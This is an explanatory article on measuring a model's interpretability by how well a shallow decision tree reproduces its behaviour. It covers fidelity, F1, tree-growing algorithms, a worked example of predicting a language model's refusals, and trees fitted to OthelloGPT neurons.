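# Measuring interpretability by fitting a shallow decision tree to a model's behaviour

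## What it means for a shallow tree to reproduce a model

Many machine-learning models, especially large neural networks, perform so many numerical operations on an input that nobody can follow them one by one. One way to measure how understandable such a model is is to test how well a small decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, can predict its behaviour. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records its outputs, trains the tree to predict them, and then checks the tree's predictions on inputs that weren't used in training. By this measure, a model is simple if a tree with only a few questions predicts it well, and opaque if no small tree does.

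### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input that ends in a prediction. For example, a tree for sorting e-mail first checks whether the message contains a link. If it doesn't, the prediction is "not spam". If it does, the tree checks whether the sender is in the recipient's address book, and predicts "not spam" if so and "spam" otherwise. The points where a path ends in a prediction are called leaves, and this tree has three. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path, which here is two.

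Each extra level can at most double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, or four at depth 2 and 1,024 at depth 10. The work needed for a single prediction grows far more slowly, because it requires answering at most d questions. Every path can also be read as a rule, such as "contains a link and comes from an unknown sender" for "spam" in the e-mail tree.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) gives the formal version. Each question has the form x_i ≤ t, where x_i is the i-th feature of the input and t is a threshold. The input goes left if the condition holds and right if it does not, until it reaches a leaf with a label. The whole tree is then a function T from inputs to labels, just as the model is a function f. Yes-or-no facts can take the same form, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The tree's feature vocabulary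 is the set of human-readable facts that the questions may use, here links and known senders.

### Agreement with the model and agreement with the truth

Ordinarily, a decision tree learns from true answers, such as people's judgements of whether each message is spam. A surrogate tree learns from a model's outputs instead. For an existing spam filter, the researcher runs every message through the filter and trains the tree on the results. The training procedure can stay the same, but the label, which is what the tree has to predict, is now the filter's output. If the filter wrongly flags every newsletter, a good surrogate tree will flag newsletters too.

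A surrogate tree can be scored on task accuracy, which is how often its predictions match the true answers, and on fidelity, which is how often they match the model's. In the mid-1990s conference paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik reported both scores for trees they had fitted to neural networks on four tasks. For comparison, they also trained trees directly on the true answers with C4.5, a standard tree-learning program of the time.

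| Task | Network's accuracy | Surrogate tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Surrogate tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

Fidelity and accuracy need separate names because they can differ, as in the promoter row, where the tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network it was supposed to imitate. High fidelity guarantees similar accuracy, but the reverse is not true. Wherever tree and model agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a tree with 94% fidelity cannot differ from its model by more than six points of accuracy. But two classifiers that are each right 80% of the time may err on entirely different inputs, and then they agree on only 60%.

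A small shortfall in fidelity can matter a good deal, because what a surrogate fails to copy may include the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict a quantity and found that a surrogate could track a network closely yet miss this advantage. In several cases, the high-fidelity surrogate did worse on the task than a linear model trained directly on the data.

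### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Plain percentage agreement is a poor guide when the behaviour of interest is rare, and researchers then often report an F1 score. Call an input positive if the model shows the behaviour on it, for instance if the filter flags the message. True positives (TP) are inputs that both the model and the tree mark as positive. False positives (FP) are positive according to the tree only, and false negatives (FN) according to the model only. Then:

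- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the tree's positive predictions that match the model;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the model's positives that the tree catches;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose the filter flags 100 of 1,000 messages, and the tree flags 90, of which 80 are among the filter's 100. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, recall is 0.80, and F1 is 160/190, or 0.84. Fidelity is higher, at 97%, because it also counts the 890 messages that neither flags, which F1 leaves out. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A tree with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

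An F1 score for a surrogate tree can measure agreement with the model or with the true answers, and published figures do both, so the score is ambiguous unless the reader knows which labels were used. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many trees, on a prostate cancer data set of 97 samples. The forest had an F1 of 0.749 against the true answers, while the single tree they extracted from it had an F1 of 0.900 against the forest's outputs. The higher score means that the tree is a good copy of a mediocre predictor. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) uses F1 to judge whether surrogates could themselves serve as predictors, so it compares their outputs with the true answers and gives each class equal weight in the average.

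### The argument behind the measure

Fidelity by itself is only a fact about two functions. To get from there to interpretability takes an argument, and a short one:

1. A person can follow a tree with few questions.
2. This tree predicts what the model does.
3. So a person can grasp the model's behaviour through the tree.

Bastani and colleagues make the stronger claim that, if the approximation is good, the tree "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model", and a data scientist can find the model's faults by inspecting the tree. This is a claim about how the model works inside, but fidelity compares only outputs. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) are more careful. They treat the surrogate's explanation as a hypothesis about why a network gave its answer, and expect it to reveal little about the network's internal representations. The argument above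 depends only on the weaker claim about behaviour.

Objections to the measure apply to different parts of this argument. Some concern whether people can follow the tree, which experiments with human readers test and which is doubtful if the features mean nothing to the reader. Others concern whether the tree predicts the model. A high score can owe more to one label being much more common than the others, or to a convenient choice of test inputs, than to how well the tree matches the model. The conclusion also assumes that predicting a model is a way of understanding it, but the model might reach the same outputs by a quite different route. Several different trees might also fit the model equally well, and Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, takes this as a reason to judge surrogates by what their users can do with them.

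Treating a low score as a sign of opacity also assumes that a model without a good shallow tree has no other short description. Models that are simple in some form other than a tree cast doubt on this assumption.

### From extracting trees to grading models

In the 1990s, researchers tried to understand what neural networks had learned by rewriting them as sets of logical rules, and they needed ways to judge the results. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes a 1995 proposal by Andrews and colleagues as among the most influential of the period. The proposal had four criteria, including fidelity.

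The main idea of Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, was to treat the network as an oracle. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as it goes deeper, because each question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN could generate new inputs that satisfied all the conditions on a path and get the network's answer for each, so it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It always extended the tree at the point where this could increase fidelity the most. Its questions could also be more complex than usual, taking the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?". These questions do not explain the trees' accuracy, because another program that used them but learned from the true answers did worse than TREPAN on all four tasks.

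Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 questions, the size of a full tree of depth four, because a faithful description of a network might otherwise be very large. On the protein-coding task, their trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5. They conceded that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and used the number of questions and symbols as a proxy.

Craven and Shavlik used fidelity to evaluate TREPAN, measuring how well the algorithm copied a given set of networks. Measuring interpretability instead involves keeping the tree-fitting procedure fixed, varying the models, and treating fidelity as a score for each model. Fidelity is calculated the same way, but it is now used to support a claim about the models' interpretability, which Craven and Shavlik did not use it for.

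That claim depended partly on an account of why a small tree should count as understandable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning" and separated several ideas that went by the name. One was simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective and that a tree's size could mean the size of the whole tree or the length of the path a single input takes. Trees don't automatically qualify, because a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) keeps this condition, counting trees as interpretable when their features, node count and depth are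 limited.

Matthew Barnett (2019), in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found Lipton's definition too strict. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, a well-understood game-playing method that picks moves by sampling many possible continuations. If a strong program of this kind were simulatable, a person could beat it by carrying out its procedure in their head. Barnett proposed a looser standard, "theory simulatability", which a model meets if a person could, after a few hours of study, run the algorithm with pen and blank paper, without looking anything up. A large network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. A commenter pointed out that a large decision tree fails for the same reason, and Barnett agreed that only small trees pass comfortably.

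Barnett's *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* suggested measuring a network's transparency by how well an algorithm that people already understand can approximate it. Barnett's example came from *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), which trained networks so that small trees would fit them, and reported that tree and network agreed on about 85 to 90% of test examples. A commenter on the post asked what to make of the network the rest of the time, and thought that whether 85 to 90% was good enough depended on how interpretability was going to contribute to safety. Barnett replied that the aim was to encourage models that are easy to inspect, so that if something went wrong people would know why, and that the trees were not meant as a specific safety strategy. The commenter then asked what happens if the failure is one of the 10 to 15% of cases where the tree and the network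 disagree. Barnett said that the hope was for greater transparency overall, without relying on the tree as a stand-in for the network, and admitted to having no good response to the question as put.

A tree's average fidelity over test inputs gives no assurance about the particular input on which a model fails, and failures may well be concentrated where the model departs from the tree. Fidelity also varies between tasks. Wu and colleagues reported values from 0.81 to 0.93 across twelve prediction tasks. The lowest was for predicting in-hospital death among patients with sepsis, where the tree and the network disagreed on nearly one case in five. *ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the model makes the same prediction there, so a user can see which paths to distrust, though not what the model is doing on those inputs.

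### One idea, many versions

The measure has no standard form. One can fix the tree's depth and report the best agreement with the model that any tree of that depth achieves, or fix the required agreement and report the smallest depth that achieves it. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), which cites Craven and Shavlik as a starting point, takes the second approach. For a permitted error rate ε and a given distribution of inputs, its measure is the depth of the shallowest tree that disagrees with the model with probability at most ε. Wu and colleagues also measure size, but they use the average number of questions an input meets in whatever tree their fitting procedure returns.

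Papers that fix the size of the tree score it in different ways. *AtomEx* (2026) fits trees of one to six questions to vision transformers, a type of network for images, and reports balanced fidelity, which stops the more common answer from dominating the score. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fit only in the neighbourhood of a single input and uses R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. On one diabetes data set, an ordinary tree reached an R² of 0.562 and a linear surrogate 0.886, so whether a model looks simple can depend on the kind of surrogate used. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives each tree one score for correctness and a separate one for explainability, which rewards small size and preferred features.

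The label can also be something other than the model's final output. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits trees to the activity of single neurons inside a transformer that plays the board game Othello. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a sample of inputs from those that must equal it on every input in the domain, which is a much stricter requirement.

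Because there is no agreed way to measure comprehensibility, Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compare interpretability only within a family of models, counting nodes for trees and non-zero coefficients for linear models. A surrogate-tree score is meant to allow comparison across families by fitting a shallow tree to each model's behaviour. Two such scores are comparable only if they use the same depth limit, feature vocabulary, label, test inputs and scoring rule.

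## How the measurement is carried out, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know how well a small tree can predict which of 5,000 prompts a language model will refuse and which it will answer. They have to choose a label, a set of inputs and a feature vocabulary, record what the model does, and then fit and score a tree at each depth.

### Choosing what to predict, and from what

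The first step is to label each reply as refusal or compliance. Some replies are hard to classify, so *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a second language model as a judge, with written rules for such cases. Declining part of a request counted as refusal, and so did correcting a harmful premise instead of answering. A reply that started with a refusal but then gave the answer counted as compliance. For replies cut to their first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the judge had to predict how an opening refusal would continue. Wrong predictions produce wrong labels, which lower the tree's score when it fails to reproduce them.

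When the behaviour is measured as a number, converting it to a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* counts a neuron as "on" when its activation is above a tenth of its maximum in the training data. A different cut-off would change the base rate and therefore the score.

The score describes the model's behaviour only on the kind of inputs the researcher has gathered. According to lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024), these can be the model's own training data or new data with the same distribution. In the example, the model refuses 1,000 of the 5,000 prompts, a base rate of 20%. It would refuse hardly any prompts in a collection of homework questions, so a tree fitted to that collection would reveal little about what triggers refusals.

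The researcher next chooses a feature vocabulary, a list of facts with definite answers that the tree can use in place of the raw text a language model receives. The list might include whether a prompt mentions a weapon or a drug, asks for instructions, names a private person, or presents itself as fiction, and how many words it has. A person or another program then has to record these facts for every prompt. If the model reacts to something that isn't on the list, such as a rude tone, the tree can capture it only through listed features that correlate with it. In a board game, the vocabulary can cover the whole board. The OthelloGPT trees choose from 320 yes-or-no features, five for each of the 64 squares: whether it is empty, whether it holds a piece of the player to move, whether it holds an opponent's piece, whether the last move was on it, and whether the last move flipped a piece there.

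The researcher then runs the model on all 5,000 prompts and stores each reply's label beside the prompt's features. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Turning this randomness off gives each prompt a single label. Otherwise, no tree can predict every reply, however simple the model's rule is.

### Dividing the data

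The researcher splits the prompts into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with refusals making up one fifth of each set. The researcher grows the tree on the training set, uses the validation set to choose settings such as the minimum number of training examples per leaf, and leaves the test set untouched until the final scoring. Near-copies of an input should all go into the same set, because otherwise the tree can score well on test inputs that are almost identical to its training inputs. Successive positions in a board game are near-copies, and the OthelloGPT study uses separate games for training and testing, 6,000 and 500 respectively.

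When data is limited, researchers often use cross-validation instead, splitting the data into parts and holding out each part in turn. Hall (2019), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, considers this sufficient for most surrogate trees. Comparing the cross-validated error with the training error also gives some indication of how stable the tree is.

A complicated model can cause a low score, but so can too few training examples. The OthelloGPT study checked for this by fitting trees to 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games and counting the neurons whose trees had an F1 above 0.7. The count had almost levelled off by 6,000 games, so more data would have changed little.

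### Growing the tree

Most studies grow the tree with CART ("classification and regression trees") or a similar algorithm. CART is a greedy method. It compares every possible question about the training examples, keeps the one that separates the labels best, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups.

"Best" needs a definition, and the usual one is based on Gini impurity. For a group of examples in which label k has the share p_k:

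Gini = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + …)

The Gini impurity of a group is the probability that two examples drawn at random from it, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 if all the labels are the same. With two labels, its maximum is 0.5, when they are equally common. The gain from a question is the impurity of the group before the split minus the average impurity of the two groups after it, weighted by their sizes.

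In the refusal example, the model refuses 600 of the 3,000 training prompts, so the impurity at the start is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. One candidate question is whether the prompt mentions a weapon or a drug:

- Yes: 900 prompts, of which the model refuses 468 (52%). Gini = 1 − 0.52² − 0.48² = 0.499.
- No: 2,100 prompts, of which it refuses 132 (6.3%). Gini = 1 − 0.063² − 0.937² = 0.118.
- Weighted average: 0.3 × 0.499 + 0.7 × 0.118 = 0.232.

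The gain is 0.32 − 0.232 = 0.088. Another candidate question is whether the prompt has more than 50 words. Suppose the model refuses 250 of the 1,000 long prompts and 350 of the 2,000 short ones. The impurities are then 0.375 and 0.289, their weighted average is 0.3175, and the gain is only 0.0025. CART also calculates the gain for every other word limit and feature. If the question about weapons and drugs still has the highest gain, it goes at the top of the tree.

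A branch stops growing when it reaches the maximum depth, when all its examples have the same label, or when it has too few examples to split. The OthelloGPT trees have a maximum depth of 4, never split a group of fewer than 100 examples, and have at least 50 examples in every leaf. Each leaf predicts the most common label among its training examples.

At depth 1, this last rule makes the refusal tree fragile. Among the prompts that mention a weapon or a drug, refusals outnumber answers by only 468 to 432. If the model had answered 19 more of them, both leaves would predict "answer", and the tree would never predict a refusal, even though its question would still separate the prompts almost as well. The *Decision Trees* manual page for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gives an arbitrary rule for exact ties, which is to predict the label that comes first in the program's numbering.

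Greedy fitting never revises an earlier question, so it may miss a better tree of the same depth. Finding the best tree generally takes so much computation that, according to scikit-learn, practical programs use greedy fitting instead.

### Scoring the tree

The researcher now runs the 1,000 test prompts through the tree and compares its predictions with the model's behaviour. The model refuses 200 of these prompts.

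| Tree | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "answer" | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| Always predicts "refusal" | 200 | 800 | 0 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Depth 1 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Depth 2 | 160 | 30 | 40 | 0.82 | 93% |
| Depth 3 | 176 | 24 | 24 | 0.88 | 95.2% |

At depth 1, the tree predicts refusal for all 300 test prompts that mention a weapon or a drug. The model refuses 150 of these, along with 50 of the other 700. At depth 2, the tree splits both groups again. Of the 300 prompts, 160 also ask for instructions, and the model refuses 140 of those. Of the other 700, 30 name a private person, and the model refuses 20 of those. The tree now predicts refusal for these 190 prompts only, which gives 160 true positives, 30 false positives and 40 false negatives. Its F1 is 2 × 160 / (2 × 160 + 30 + 40) = 320/390, or 0.82.

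Fidelity at depth 2 is 93%, but always predicting "answer" already gives 80% without any questions. Adding the first question leaves fidelity at 80% but raises F1 from 0 to 0.60. F1 also needs a baseline, because always predicting "refusal" gives 0.33. Without baselines like these, a reader can't tell how much the questions contribute.

The gap between accuracy and F1 can be much wider in practice. *ACT* (2025) lists results for trees of depth 3 to 10 on several data sets. These trees were trained on true answers, so they are not surrogates, but accuracy and F1 are calculated the same way. On a data set about customers leaving a bank, the tree of depth 3 had a test accuracy of 80.7% but an F1 of 4.5%, which made it nearly useless for finding the customers who left.

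### Repeating over depths

The researcher plots the score against the depth. In the example, F1 rises from 0.60 at depth 1 to 0.82 at depth 2 and 0.88 at depth 3, so the third question adds much less than the second. More depth tends to improve the fit to the training data, but the test score can fall once the tree starts to fit chance patterns in that data. On another data set in *ACT*, training accuracy rose from 82.4% at depth 3 to 94.1% at depth 10, while test accuracy peaked at 85.5% at depth 7 and fell back to 83.5% at depth 10. The number of examples needed to fill a tree doubles with every level, and scikit-learn's documentation suggests starting at depth 3. A researcher who reports only one depth should choose it in advance or with the validation set, since picking the best of several test scores makes the result look better than it is.

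A researcher can summarise the curve with one number, either the score at a fixed depth or the smallest depth that reaches a fixed score, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose a second model also refuses 200 of the test prompts, but almost all of these refusals occur when three particular features are present together.

| | F1 at depth 1 | F1 at depth 2 | F1 at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
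| First model | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

With one question, answers outnumber refusals in both leaves of the second model's tree, so the tree never predicts a refusal. With two questions, it predicts refusal for 340 prompts and is correct for 190 of them. The third question removes most of the incorrect refusal predictions.

At a fixed depth of 3, the second model looks simpler, because its tree has an F1 of 0.91 and the first model's has 0.88. At a fixed F1 of 0.80, the first model looks simpler, because it needs a tree of depth 2 and the second needs depth 3. Changing the fixed number can also reverse the ranking. The first model is ahead at depth 2, and the second is ahead if the target is 0.90, which the first model's tree doesn't reach by depth 3. A fixed depth suits a reader with limited time to follow a tree, and a fixed score suits one who needs predictions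 of a certain reliability, so publishing the whole curve of F1 against depth serves both.

### Numerical outputs and several classes

When the model's output is a number, the tree can predict the number itself. Each leaf gives the average output of its training examples, and CART chooses questions that reduce the squared error instead of the Gini impurity. The usual score is then

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between tree and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and their mean).

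Suppose the model's probabilities of refusing four prompts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and the tree predicts 0.15 for the first two and 0.85 for the others. The squared differences between the tree's predictions and the model's probabilities add up to 0.05. The squared differences between the model's probabilities and their mean of 0.5 add up to 0.54, so R² is 1 − 0.05/0.54, or about 0.91. A tree that always predicted the mean would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

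The tree's depth is limited because a good fit is weaker evidence of interpretability when the surrogate can be any size. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and an analyst each wrote formulas to imitate 32 clinical models. The language model, which could only query the models, had the higher R² in 28 cases, but its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's. These surrogates were formulas, but a tree of unlimited depth raises the same problem.

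With more than two classes, such as "refuses", "answers in part" and "answers", researchers often use macro-averaged F1. They calculate F1 for each class in turn, treating it as positive and all the others as negative, and take the plain average. *Interpreting Random Forests* writes this for K classes as

Macro-F1 = (1/K) × Σ_k 2TP_k / (2TP_k + FP_k + FN_k).

The macro average of F1 gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. It can also be used with two classes, where it is easy to confuse with the ordinary F1. At depth 2 in the refusal example, F1 is 0.82 for refusals and 0.96 for answers, so the macro average is 0.89. The tree that always predicts "answer" has an F1 of 0 for refusals but a macro average of 0.44. A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists reporting fidelity separately for each class as another option for unbalanced data.

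### Other ways to measure the tree's size

A tree's depth is the length of its longest path, and most inputs may take a shorter one. The average path length is the mean number of steps an input takes to reach its prediction. In *ACT*, whose trees use questions written in ordinary language, a prediction typically passes through about three nodes even when the tree has depth 4.

Other researchers count leaves or nodes, which measures the effort of reading the whole tree. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, describe the number of leaves as a common measure of a tree's simplicity. To compare trees with other kinds of model, they also propose "decision complexity", the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. For a tree they count all questions and leaves, and for a neural network all connections. Counting every node overstates the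 work of using a tree for a single input, because a full tree of depth 3 has 15 nodes but each prediction takes only three questions.

Trees with the same number of leaves can differ in depth. *Interpreting Random Forests* generally requires every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training examples, which allows at most ten leaves. A tree with ten leaves can have depth 4 if it is balanced, or depth 9 if every question splits off a single leaf. The number of leaves possible at a given depth also depends on how many answers each question can have, which can be more than two in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026). With four branches per question, a tree of depth 2 can have 16 leaves, as many as a yes-or-no tree of depth 4. That paper reports accuracy, path length and size together, so readers can see how the extra branches affect all three.

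### Generating inputs for the lower branches

The 3,000 training prompts would leave fewer than 12 per leaf, on average, in a full tree of depth 8. Like TREPAN, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues makes up for such shortages by having the model label newly generated inputs. It works with numerical features, and the new inputs always land where the tree needs them:

1. Fit a probability distribution P to the training inputs. Bastani and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians, which is a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own weight and with its own centre and spread for every feature. Within a cluster, the features vary independently.
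2. Start with a single leaf that predicts the model's most common output.
3. For each leaf, collect the conditions on the path that leads to it. However many there are, they reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit for each feature, s_i < x_i ≤ t_i, so the inputs that reach a leaf fill a box.
4. Draw n new inputs from the part of P inside the box. To do this, multiply each cluster's weight by the share of the cluster that lies in the box, pick a cluster with probability proportional to the result, and draw each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits of the box.
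5. Run the model on the new inputs and use its outputs to estimate the gain of each possible question.
6. Split the leaf with the highest gain, and give each of the two new leaves the model's most common output there. Return to step 3 until the tree reaches its size limit or no question has any gain.

The share in step 4 is easy to calculate because the features are independent within a cluster. For a feature with centre μ and spread σ, the share between the limits s and t is Φ((t − μ)/σ) − Φ((s − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Multiplying these values over all features gives the share of the cluster in the box.

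For a leaf with conditions C, the gain in step 5 uses the impurity

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C],

which is the Gini impurity of the model's outputs in the leaf times the probability that an input reaches it. The gain is H of the leaf minus H of the two leaves that would replace it. The factor Pr[C] directs growth to where most inputs go. A leaf with the maximum two-label impurity of 0.5 that only 1% of inputs reach can yield a gain of at most 0.005. A fairly pure leaf, with an impurity of 0.1, can yield up to 0.03 if 30% of inputs reach it.

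An older method, "born-again trees", also generates inputs, but it draws them from the whole distribution and discards those that fall outside the box. If the box contains 0.1% of the distribution, this method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 usable inputs, whereas drawing directly inside the box needs only 1,000.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the extracted tree approaches the greedy tree that unlimited data would produce. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an n for which the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that P has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded range and that there are no exact ties between questions. The guarantee covers only sampling error. The greedy tree may itself be a poor copy of the model, and generating more data would not improve it.

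To test the method, they compared its trees with CART trees fitted to the model's outputs on the original training inputs. These are some of the results on held-out test inputs, as medians over 20 random splits of the data:

| Model imitated | Measure of fidelity | Extracted tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
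| Breast cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology, neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Student grades, random forest | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Pendulum, control policy | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The extracted tree did better in all twelve comparisons, though often by a small margin. In the first row, the same kind of forest on the same data gets a fidelity score of 0.82 or 0.90 depending on how the researcher fits the tree. That gap is large enough to reverse a comparison between two models graded by fidelity.

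Trees with similar fidelity can also perform very differently. In an earlier workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used trees to imitate a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. With 31 nodes each, the extracted tree chose the controller's action in 86.8% of test cases and the CART tree in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree earned 35.6, compared with the controller's 200. This is probably because a controller acts repeatedly, so a few wrong moves at critical moments can end a run early.

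An extracted tree with only seven nodes earned 152.3. Its single rule was to push the cart to the right exactly when the pole's velocity was at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. Small trees also helped find mistakes. Bastani and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until recurrence as a feature, which reveals the answer. They then extracted a seven-node tree from each of ten random splits of the data. All ten trees used that feature, and six tested it first.

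The questions in an extracted tree are less stable than one might expect from the scores. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and checked how often two of them had the same question in the same place. The questions matched 52% of the time with n = 2,000 and 67% with n = 20,000. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

The distribution used to generate inputs treats features as independent within each cluster, so the algorithm can produce patients with combinations of diagnoses that no real patient has, and the tree may waste questions on them. Bastani and colleagues used generated inputs only to grow the trees and scored the trees on real held-out inputs, so wasted questions lower the measured fidelity rather than inflate it. Text has no numeric ranges to sample from. To add examples to a sparse branch of the refusal tree, the researcher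 would have to write new prompts that meet all its conditions, or have a language model write them, and then check that they resemble the prompts the model under study will receive.

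## Trees fitted to single units inside a network

In the refusal example, the tree predicted the model's final output. The same procedure can fit a tree that predicts whether a single unit inside a network, such as a neuron, is "on" or "off". A high score then means a few questions about the input are enough to tell when the unit is active. Most of the direct evidence comes from small transformers trained on a board game.

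A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers number the layers from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth.

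### Why researchers use Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, now known as OthelloGPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network receives only the list of moves so far, without the board or the rules, and predicts the next move. Since the games contain no strategy, the best it can do is spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves. On unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any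 games that began with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, however. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The network's rules are therefore close to Othello's but not identical.

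In a board game, a short program can replay any list of moves and report the state of every square, so nobody has to judge whether a feature such as "there is a knight on F3" is present. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, chose chess and Othello for this reason. Nobody has a similar list of the features that a good description of a language model should contain. Karvonen and colleagues also warned that even in a game, researchers choose the list of features and may leave out something the network uses.

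How the facts are worded also matters. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. Probes for whether a square was black, white or empty reached at most 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held an opponent's disc reached 99.6%. When Nanda and colleagues altered the activations along the second set of probes' directions, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the alteration. The network therefore uses "mine" and "yours" in choosing moves, which is a good reason to include them among the facts the trees can use. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan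 and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that they all learn the board's layout.

### From hand-written patterns to fitted trees

A research report from 2024 described OthelloGPT's method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each concern a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in layer 1 helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron also fires when one of those discs belongs to the wrong player, but later layers correct the mistake.

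The report listed the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, then checked which neurons switch on for a group of patterns that all allow the same move. It found 610 neurons that matched such a group with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 board positions. The search could only find neurons whose rules were combinations of patterns already on the list.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work by fitting decision trees, which can combine any of 320 facts about the board. The study fitted two kinds of depth-4 tree to the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. One kind predicts whether a neuron is on or off and is scored by F1, and the other predicts the neuron's activation and is scored by R². In layer 5, 913 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. High-scoring neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where earlier work had found neurons that help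 identify legal moves.

Each path through a tree is a rule, so a neuron's full rule is that at least one path to an "on" leaf applies. The study's software simplifies the conditions, for instance by turning "not the opponent's and not empty" into "mine". A user can also enter a board pattern, and the software lists the neurons whose rules the pattern satisfies.

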